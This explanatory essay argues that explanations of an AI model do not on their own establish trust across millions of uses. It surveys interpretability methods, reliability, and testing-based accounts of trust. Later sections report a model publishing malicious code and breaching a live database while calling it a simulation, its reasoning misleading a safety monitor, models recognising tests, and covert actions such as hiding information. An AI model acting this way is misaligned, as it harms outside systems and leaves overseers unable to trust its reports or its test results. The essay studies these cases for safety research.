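# Why explaining an AI model's behaviour does not by itself establish trust when it runs on millions of instances

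## What it means to explain a model, and what it means to trust one

Explainability, which many researchers call interpretability, is the study of why artificial intelligence (AI) models produce the outputs they do. An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic on a large set of stored numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a developer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to what the developers want. The resulting model often works without anyone knowing quite how. Banks use models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini use large language models, which produce text.

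People deciding whether to trust a model often ask for an explanation of its behaviour, as they might ask a doctor or a loan officer to explain a decision. This is sensible for a single decision. It is less clear what an explanation adds when a model answers billions of messages a day and only the user reads most of the answers, and that depends on what we mean by explanation and trust.

### Local and general explanations

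Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan. She asks why, and the bank replies that her score fell below the cutoff because her debts come to 48% of her income and she missed two payments last year. The bank has given her a local explanation, which is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton writes in the later magazine version of his essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a refused applicant might use the reasons to strengthen the next application, or to contest a false premise in the hope of overturning the decision.

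A regulator, by contrast, would want to know how the bank's model treats applicants in general. The bank might answer that every missed payment lowers an applicant's score by the same number of points, whatever else is in the file. A general explanation like this one describes how a model, or part of it, behaves over many inputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) trace the two kinds of explanation to different strands of research, one that began with the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" and another that began with "How did my model solve this general class of problems?"

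The general explanation can be complete if the model is small enough. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a borrower and converts the total into a probability, and it has cited interpretability as a reason for the choice. Anyone who has the formula can work out any score. But Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that even a linear formula can have too many variables for a person to hold in mind. A large language model has billions of weights, and reading them one by one would not explain how it behaves.

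### The main methods

Researchers have therefore built tools that produce explanations of models too complicated to read. Several of them explain one case at a time.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered versions of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. The applicant sees the formula. *The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the rule for choosing it, which is to pick the simple formula *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). Here *f* is the real model, *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f*, π is the weighting by closeness to the original input, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. A formula that imitates the model well near this applicant and badly everywhere else can still score very well.

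SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides an output among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a payoff among players who earned it together. For each input, it averages how much the output changes when that input is revealed, over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. Suppose the average applicant has a 70% chance of approval and this one has 30%. SHAP might assign −25 points to her debts, −20 to the missed payments and +5 to a long-standing account, which add up to the 40-point drop. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion possible orders, so for complicated models the software generally relies on shortcuts or estimates.

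Gradient methods use calculus to compute how fast the output would change if each input changed very slightly, and often display the result as a heat map over an image or a sentence. Integrated gradients, a widely used version, adds up these rates along a path from a blank baseline to the actual input.

An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees the output. For example, if an applicant's debts exceed 45% of income and they have missed two payments, the model refuses the application at least 95% of the time, whatever else is in the file. A counterfactual explanation is a small change that would have reversed the result, such as debts of 35% of income instead of 48%. An anchor also applies to other applicants who meet its conditions, though there may be few of them.

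Mechanistic interpretability looks for general explanations inside the network. Researchers break the network's activity into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Individual neurons make poor parts because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers now look instead for features, patterns of internal activity that they match to a concept such as "Texas". A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out part of the computation. Circuits can help explain a single case or the model's behaviour in general. A circuit traced on one prompt explains the model's behaviour on that prompt, but researchers must test separately whether the same circuit operates on others.

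Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network's decision-making. They define it as the ability to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Someone who could make such predictions would know a great deal about how often the model fails. In the same review, Sharkey and colleagues judge that the field still has a long way to go.

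All these methods can produce explanations that are clear, plausible and false. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. LIME approximates the model with a simple formula, which may reach the same answer in a different way. Explanations in words carry a similar risk. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a system in which one model chose moves in a game and a second model put the strategy into words. The developers trained the second model to match explanations that human players had given, which rewards it for sounding like a person explaining a move. Lipton adds that people's own explanations may be no more faithful, since the processes by which people decide and explain may be distinct.

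### Trust as a feeling and trust with grounds

Lipton noticed that researchers kept offering interpretability as a route to trust without defining trust. He argued that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy and "interpretability would serve no purpose". So anyone who thinks explanations matter to trust must mean more by trust than confidence in performance.

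Trust in a model could mean feeling at ease with it. People may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding is of no practical use. Explanations may well produce this ease, but they don't make the model more reliable. Running LIME or SHAP on a refused application doesn't change the model's weights, so the model will fail as often after the explanation as before it. The explanation can change only what people know, and only if it is faithful and they draw the right conclusion from it.

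Lipton's other possible meanings of trust have more substance. Accuracy in tests may not measure what people care about. For example, one might trust a crime-forecasting model to predict crime rates accurately, but not to correct for racial bias in its training data or for its own effect in sending more police to neighbourhoods that are already over-policed. A model can also score well in tests for the wrong reason. If the only orange objects in a set of photographs are basketballs, a model may learn to label every orange object a basketball, and it will still score well on other photographs from the same set. A faithful explanation would expose this, and I think the best reason to want explanations is that they provide this kind of evidence. Finally, trust may mean being comfortable handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model errs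 only where people also err, relying on it loses no accuracy, but if it errs where people would have been right, there may always be some advantage in keeping a person in charge.

These share an expectation about how the model will behave in use, which evidence can support or undermine. From here on, "warranted trust" means reliance supported by evidence that the model is reliable. A person's feeling of trust can differ from what the evidence supports. A borrower may feel reassured by a well-written letter from a bank whose model is terrible, and a clerk may distrust a model that has an excellent record.

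### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a model does not fail in a stated way on an input from the deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs the model receives in real use rather than in tests. If *p* is the probability of failure on an input drawn at random from that mix, reliability is 1 − *p*, and we should expect about *N* × *p* failures over *N* uses. Chatbot answers are usually generated partly at random, so *p* also averages over the different answers a chatbot might give to the same input.

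The words "in a stated way" matter because one model may get a date wrong once in a hundred answers and give dangerous medical advice once in ten million, and a single figure for both would be useless. A failure probability also counts every failure of the stated kind equally, so anyone who cares about severity has to include it in the description of the failure.

The mix of inputs matters just as much, because a change in the mix can change *p* while the model stays the same. Lipton retells the case of a model trained on hospital records that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true in the records, presumably because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatics might have lost the treatment that made the prediction correct. Credit scoring has a milder version of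 this problem. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without spending more, which may make the score a worse guide to who repays. FICO's formula is about as easy to explain as a useful model can be, and the explanation helps borrowers improve their ratio this way.

### Why a million copies differ from a million employees

An instance is one running copy of a model, and all instances of a model share the same weights. A server can work on many conversations at once from a single stored set of weights, and people usually count each conversation or task as an instance.

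Suppose a bank employs a million loan clerks, and each misjudges one file in a hundred for reasons peculiar to that clerk, such as fatigue or a gap in training. Because the clerks err on different files, an applicant who appeals to a second clerk has about a 99% chance of a correct decision. Now suppose the bank replaces the clerks with copies of one model that misjudges every file showing income in a foreign currency, and that one file in a hundred shows such income. The error rate is still 1%, but the same applicants are now misjudged at every branch, and appealing to a second copy does not help because it has the same fault.

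Shared weights have advantages too. The bank would have to interview its clerks one by one, whereas testing one copy tests them all, and a single repair reaches every copy that receives the new weights. But the bank cannot test in advance everything the copies will meet. Each instance works from its own context, which is all the text and data in front of it, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages, documents, web pages and the results of earlier steps. One copy drafts a wedding speech while another reads a medical history in Burmese. A fault that most contexts never trigger will still appear in the few that do trigger it, so good behaviour in one conversation is weak evidence about a very different one.

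### The present scale

Models now run in an enormous number of contexts. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Google's models also handled nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute from outside software, or about 46 trillion a day. Both companies run more than one model, so these totals are upper limits on the reach of any one set of weights.

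*What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that in mid-2025 more than 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second. Extrapolating from that rate, 1.2 billion users would send over four billion a day. Even at the 2025 volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, while a test of ten thousand prompts would most likely not show it once. In the sections that follow, "rare failure" means a failure so infrequent that ordinary tests seldom show it, though it recurs in mass use.

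The way people use ChatGPT is also changing. Rijo reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) that writing fell from 34% to 21% of requests after July 2024, and that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%. OpenAI found in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that people who mainly use a language other than English are now more than half of active users, and that six months after signing up, people had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. A set of test questions that matched real use in 2024, or that was mostly in English, would be a poor sample of what people ask today.

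An explanation covers a particular case or component, such as one refusal, one prompt or one circuit. Reliability depends on how the model behaves across all its uses, most of which no one will examine and some of which do not resemble anything in the tests. Even if the refused applicant receives a perfectly faithful explanation of exactly why the model turned her down, she will not know how many of the bank's other applicants it has wrongly refused. Inferring reliability from explanations requires further argument or evidence connecting the cases people have explained with those they have not.

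## The view that understanding how a model works is the ground for trusting it

Some researchers think that if we know how a model reaches its outputs, we can go beyond the cases we have explained and work out what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

### Judging a model from a few explained cases

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, separates trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once in use. A doctor reading one diagnosis needs the first kind of trust, and a hospital deciding whether to install the system needs the second. Ribeiro and his colleagues wrote that explaining one prediction is "not sufficient to evaluate and assess trust in the model as a whole", and proposed explaining several well-chosen predictions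 instead.

One example in the LIME paper was a model that sorted posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". It classified 94% of the test posts correctly. To explain how the model classified a particular post, LIME runs it on copies of the post with random words deleted, then fits a simple formula to the results. A copy at distance *D* from the original gets the weight exp(−*D*²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the copies grow less similar. The formula uses only a handful of words and gives each a number showing how far its presence pushes this post towards one label.

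The explanations showed the model relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the model on web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after they removed many of the misleading words by hand, scored 69.0% on the web pages, although it scored lower than the first on the original test, at 88.6%. Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the first version, but workers recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, usually picked the second after comparing explanations of six posts.

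People have time to read only a few explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues built a second tool, SP-LIME, to choose them. It runs LIME on every example in a collection and gives each word an overall importance, which is the square root of the sum of its weights (ignoring sign) across all the explanations. It then repeatedly picks the example whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet shown, until it reaches the number the person is willing to read. Finding the best set is impractical for a large collection, but this method guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest achievable total importance.

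SP-LIME is good at finding a model's habits but poor at finding its rare failures. A word with a weight of 1 in each of ten thousand explanations has an importance of 100, while a word with the same weight in only one explanation has an importance of 1. Someone with time for six examples will probably never see the rare word. If the word that triggers a failure does not occur in the collection, SP-LIME cannot show it.

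In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

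Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same images with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that led to the prediction. Afterward, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

The change is large, but the students answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group looked at the pictures again without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. They saw only a bad model, so the experiment did not test whether explanations would have made them trust a good one. The fault was also easy to expose, because the background drove every prediction and almost any explained case would have revealed it.

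### Predicting behaviour from a mechanism

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, made a more ambitious version of the argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Ordinary software does what a programmer wrote it to do, but AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase Amodei takes from Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. Amodei argues that because developers do not understand the structure that emerges from training, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out.

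Amodei gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into providing what its developers trained it to withhold. A huge number of jailbreaks are possible, and developers currently learn that one exists only when somebody finds it. Amodei writes that if developers could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. More generally, he thinks interpretability could help "set bounds on the range of possible errors".

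Engineers have this sort of knowledge about bridges. An engineer can calculate the heaviest load a bridge will safely carry from the dimensions of its beams and the strength of its steel. Unlike a test, the calculation covers loads she has never tried, including combinations of traffic that have never occurred.

Suppose the bank's analysts trace how its model reads income and find that it uses the number and ignores the currency. They now know that it will misjudge every file showing income in a foreign currency, even if their test set contained none. Since every instance has the same weights, they also know that this will happen at every branch. This is why the view is so attractive for a model in mass use, since understanding one mechanism could let people predict what happens in millions of cases that no one will ever read.

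Amodei also wants to look inside models because some researchers worry that a model could learn to deceive people, which would make its good behaviour in tests weak evidence. He compares relying on that behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He therefore wants interpretability to be an independent check on a model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intended. He says developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on interpretability results, because the results would then stop being independent evidence. Using them too often to decide how to change the training would gradually have the same effect.

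Researchers can already do some of this on a small scale. When a Claude model is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". If the same circuit handles other cities, researchers could predict the model's answers to new questions. They can also check an explanation by changing the model's internal activity. When Anthropic amplified a feature it had matched to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes.

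Amodei hopes that interpretability will eventually provide a check-up, like a brain scan, that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a model. He bet strongly that it would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic also set a nearer goal, that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

### Searching for planted faults

Amodei's essay describes an auditing game in which Anthropic tested whether teams could diagnose a flaw that had been planted in a model. A "red team" deliberately introduced a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

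The organisers of such a game can mark each diagnosis right or wrong, which is rarely possible with a real model. But a team that uses interpretability alongside other methods might have succeeded without it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that compared AI agents with and without a particular interpretability tool. The tool uses one language model to describe another model's internal activity in plain English, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. The describing and reconstructing models are trained together to bring the reconstruction close to the original. Agents with this tool investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They did better than agents using the baseline methods, and could succeed even without access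 to the misaligned model's training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool on a real model, Claude Opus 4.6, before Anthropic released it. They found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated, although its output didn't mention this, and they corroborated their findings with other methods. This is the kind of information Amodei hoped for, since testing the model's outputs alone would have missed it.

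A clean audit result is stronger evidence of safety when the audit misses fewer faults. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious fault, and that an audit catches 90% of serious faults and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 2%. If the audit catches only half of serious faults, the chance falls to about 11%. Auditors can estimate the catch rate by planting faults, but the estimate will be too high if natural faults are harder to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a study announced on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026, tested the company's audits on models trained to sabotage it overtly. A fault that appears only in unusual circumstances could be much harder to catch.

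### Investigating real incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that several of its models had broken into real computer systems. It published its findings that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open.

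Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most serious. The model published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, a public library that programmers use to share Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked its access credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model repeatedly described all this as a simulation in its written reasoning.

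In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to attack real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The investigators used two interpretability tools to check whether Mythos 5's internal activity matched its written reasoning.

The first tool turns the model's internal activity into English. The model explicitly referred to the environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these, or 19%, the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no doubt that it was simulated. The second tool measures how closely the model's activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. Signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called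 the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a matched comparison.

Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own, though weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The English descriptions can be false, because training rewards them for containing enough information to reconstruct the activity and does not explicitly reward faithfulness. Some descriptions may also reflect only the text the model was writing. For example, the tool described the model as "building a justification for continuing" while the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated.

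Experiments on the model's behaviour produced larger differences. The investigators showed each result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real at only about 1% of actions. The investigators also reran the model with edited evidence from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. Signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when they added a line stating explicitly that the host was live on the public internet.

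These experiments show which evidence changes the model's behaviour without anyone having to interpret its internal activity. Anthropic still says it most trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about the reruns and the internal tools.

The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an automated system that looks for dangerous behaviour. When the investigators ran the monitor on the incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning's references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. When they removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. The written explanation therefore made the model look more trustworthy than its actions did.

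The internal tools helped investigators study these incidents after a search through records of the models' actions had found them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident. It then widened the search to 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The tool that produces English descriptions could not have filled this gap by itself, because it describes the activity that a particular input causes, and somebody has to run the model on the right kind of input first.

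Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the main long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

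The 2027 goal could still be met despite this change, since a tool might detect most problems without anyone understanding the whole model. But the missed warning suggests that Anthropic was still far from meeting it in September 2026. Amodei (2026) still thinks it matters to see inside a model, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of one depends partly on how well they can do so. He writes that it also depends on careful training and on developers' willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

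### Explanation in law

Some laws already require explanations. Amodei points out that opacity is a legal obstacle to using AI for mortgage assessments where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, if those decisions rest on the output of a system the Act lists as "high-risk". The list includes most credit scoring. Someone refused a loan on the basis of such a system could ask the bank to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision.

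Under the Act, this explanation does not count as evidence that the model works. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them while they are running, and override or stop them. Under Article 72 the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyse data on how it performs after sale. A bank could therefore give every refused applicant a proper explanation while using a model that broke the accuracy rules.

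An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### What the argument has to assume

An explanation can justify trust in a model across all its uses only if it is faithful and covers the cases that nobody has examined. Engineers can assume both about their explanation of a bridge because they have measured the steel and know that the same physical laws will apply when the next lorry crosses. Researchers know far less about language models. In 2025 Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believed that even a small model might contain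 a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3% of the model's concepts at best. It had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

A low percentage matters because the missing parts may do something important. The bank's analysts might give a perfectly faithful account of how the model handles income in pounds without finding the separate circuit that handles income in yen. LIME's explanations have the same limitation, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged, and so do circuits traced on single prompts. To rule out a failure by understanding alone, the analysts would need reason to think they had found every part of the model that could cause it. Otherwise they would need other evidence of how often the parts they had not found make the model fail.

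## The view that measured performance is the ground for trust

Counting failures supplies that evidence directly, and some philosophers and machine-learning researchers think trust should rest on it. In their view, the bank should trust its model if the model has correctly judged enough files like next year's, even if no one can explain how. They hold that warranted trust does not require an explanation, because people can have good evidence of reliability without one. They also hold that an explanation is not enough, because someone can understand a good deal about how a model works and still not know how often it fails.

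People rely on many things they cannot explain. Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, but gradually come to trust the device.

### Trust as a contract about behaviour

Shen argues that saying one trusts a model means little unless one also says what one trusts it to do. Shen therefore treats trust as a contract with three parts: a mix of inputs, a set of tasks that each score some aspect of the model's behaviour on those inputs, and a rule that turns the scores into success or failure. The bank's contract might cover next year's applications. One task could measure the share of good borrowers whom the model refuses, and another the gap in that share between men and women. The rule might count the model as successful if the share stays under 2% and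 the gap under half a percentage point. A model that meets this contract could still fail one about privacy.

The model's trustworthiness under a contract is then *P*(*S*(*f*, *T*, *D*) = 1 | *B*), where *f* is the model, *T* the tasks, *D* the mix of inputs, *S* the rule for success and *B* a person's evidence about the model's behaviour. This probability is that person's degree of belief that the model will succeed, so a regulator and a bank with different evidence can reasonably assign it different values.

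Shen calls each item in *B* a behaviour certificate, which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about what the model will do. People can grade a certificate on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether it bears on the contract, and whether they can understand it. A mathematical proof might be entirely correct but have very little relevance to the contract. Some developers of early medical models drew a relevant conclusion that their evidence did not support when they tested a model on one hospital's patients and concluded that it would work at another hospital.

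An explanation can also support trust, because it lets people make predictions they can test. Suppose researchers find that an image classifier uses spoons to recognise photographs labelled "chocolate sauce". They can then predict that it will probably mislabel photographs of spoons without sauce and of sauce without spoons, which anyone can check with new photographs.

### Why running a model matters more than reading it

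Shen separates testing from interpretation by describing four levels of access to a model. At level 0 a person does not know that the model exists, although it may be making decisions about them. At level 1 they know about it but can run it little or not at all. At level 2 they can run it on any input but cannot see inside it, and at level 3 they can also see how it works. The refused applicant is at level 1, while the bank's analysts may be at level 2 or 3.

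The central argument is that level 3 is unnecessary for judging whether a model will keep its contract. To judge this, people need to know how the model behaves on the inputs and tasks the contract covers, and someone at level 2 can find out because they can run the model on any inputs and tasks.

This follows almost by definition, but it assumes that the tester has the right inputs, and Shen acknowledges that testers often do not. If they have plenty of samples from the contract's mix of inputs, they can estimate the failure rate directly. Otherwise they have to infer it from other data. Even a bank with excellent records has this problem, because it never learns whether the people it refused loans would have repaid them.

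A test result from one instance applies to all the others because a model always produces the same output for the same input, if we count the random numbers it uses as part of that input. But the result may not apply to an input that differs by one sentence.

Shen also argues that reading a complicated model is not enough. Engineers may trust a simple program after reading its code, but they test a complicated one. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about some code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Shen adds that, for some programs, nobody can answer certain questions about their behaviour without running them. I find that less persuasive, because running a program does not always answer such questions either, since one that has not stopped after a year might still stop later.

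Shen still thinks interpretability is useful, especially for finding faults. One wrong mechanism can show that a model will fail on a whole class of inputs, as with the bank's model that ignores currencies. But even if dozens of a model's mechanisms are sensible, it may still fail because of something else. Interpretation can also require less data than testing, and it can help when people have not yet worked out what they want. For example, someone might see that a model is unfair before deciding which definition of fairness it violates.

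### The case from philosophy

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether "interpretability" has a precise enough meaning to guide anyone. Krishnan argues that people usually want it as a means to other ends, such as justifying a belief or avoiding discrimination, and that they can often pursue those ends directly. The bank can compare error rates between groups of applicants to find out whether its model discriminates. If it insists on interpreting the model first, it confuses one possible solution with the problem it is trying to solve.

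Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave a more general account of justified trust in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, people can know it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing how eyes work. Under their version for computers, computational reliabilism, a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if there is good evidence that the algorithm is reliable. That evidence can come from tests against the world, checks on how the algorithm responds to changed assumptions, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

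People who hold this view do not think a reliable prediction settles what to do. If an operation would reliably prolong a patient's life, the doctor still needs to know whether the patient wants it. A bank may know an applicant's chance of default and still have to decide what chance is too high.

Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem. Any belief comes from a process that we can describe broadly or narrowly, and the success rate may differ depending on the description. The bank's model could be 99% reliable across all applications overall but 0% on those with foreign income. An applicant paid in yen would want to know the second figure. Shen's contracts help because they require people to name the inputs, but someone still has to think to ask about foreign income.

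### How far the comparison with drugs carries over

Medicine is a good example of relying on results without an explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades, although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, verifying that a treatment works can matter more than explaining why. Lithium is the closer parallel to a tested model, because aspirin came into use long before modern controlled trials.

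Medicine also shows how a good explanation can mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors reasonably expected that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989, patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but researchers had to count deaths to find out whether this saved lives.

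The comparison works well for a model with one job, such as reading one kind of scan. Researchers can test it on patients like those it will be used for and count its errors. A chatbot is more like a drug that people take for every complaint, including some that did not exist during the trial. The mix of requests to ChatGPT has shifted noticeably in about two years, while human biology hardly changes in that time. Developers also replace their models every few months, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

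A model should be easier to test than a drug in one respect, because researchers can give exactly the same conversation to two models, while a patient cannot take the drug and the placebo at the same moment. However, medical researchers can usually keep patients from knowing which one they received, since knowing could affect the results. It may be much harder to keep a language model from recognising a test.

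### Certifying performance, and convincing other people

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, propose that scientific communities develop protocols for certifying how well AI systems perform, instead of trying to explain outputs after the fact. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Afroogh and colleagues call dependence on verified performance "reliance" and keep "trust" for psychological confidence.

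Afroogh and colleagues also see something paradoxical in explaining an opaque model with a simpler one, as LIME does. If the simple model matched the original, people could understand the original without a separate explanation. If it does not match, it may misrepresent what the original computes. I think this asks too much of an explanation. LIME's formulas were approximations, but they still exposed the classifier that relied on the word "Posting". Afroogh and colleagues themselves accept interpretability as technical analysis of the model.

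Experts could check only a tiny share of a chatbot's outputs, so a certificate would have to state which uses the sample represents and for how long. A certificate for medical questions in English would be little evidence of how well the chatbot answers legal questions in Burmese.

Measured behaviour may also be the only evidence that persuades people outside the laboratory. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical tool that reads a model's internal activity and reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences. Nobody can understand how the action would cause them, even after hearing an explanation. The essay predicts that the tool's report would not persuade the relevant people to take strong and expensive action, such as withdrawing the model, even if the tool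 had excellent theoretical and experimental support.

This argument is about persuasion, and the tool could still be right. But a company that withdraws a model with a billion users has to justify the decision to people who cannot evaluate the tool. It is much easier to show them that the model published malicious code. Redwood Research therefore thinks internal methods could help most by leading researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly bad. Researchers would need to avoid searching for such inputs too aggressively, since with enough effort they might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence might also persuade people if it reliably predicted the model's later behaviour.

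### When a model recognises the test

Measured performance supports trust only to the extent that the tests match real use. A test can fall short by covering the wrong subjects or by being recognisable as a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined the second problem before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in work behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same figure.

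A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's audits looked for a connection between this awareness and the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

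Researchers can measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by editing the model's written reasoning and letting it continue. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, a research newsletter, describes an experiment of this kind on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. Removing signs that the model had recognised a test raised the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, from 13.2% to 24.2%, while adding such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. If a model like this recognised tests but not real use, its test results could understate the problem by almost half.

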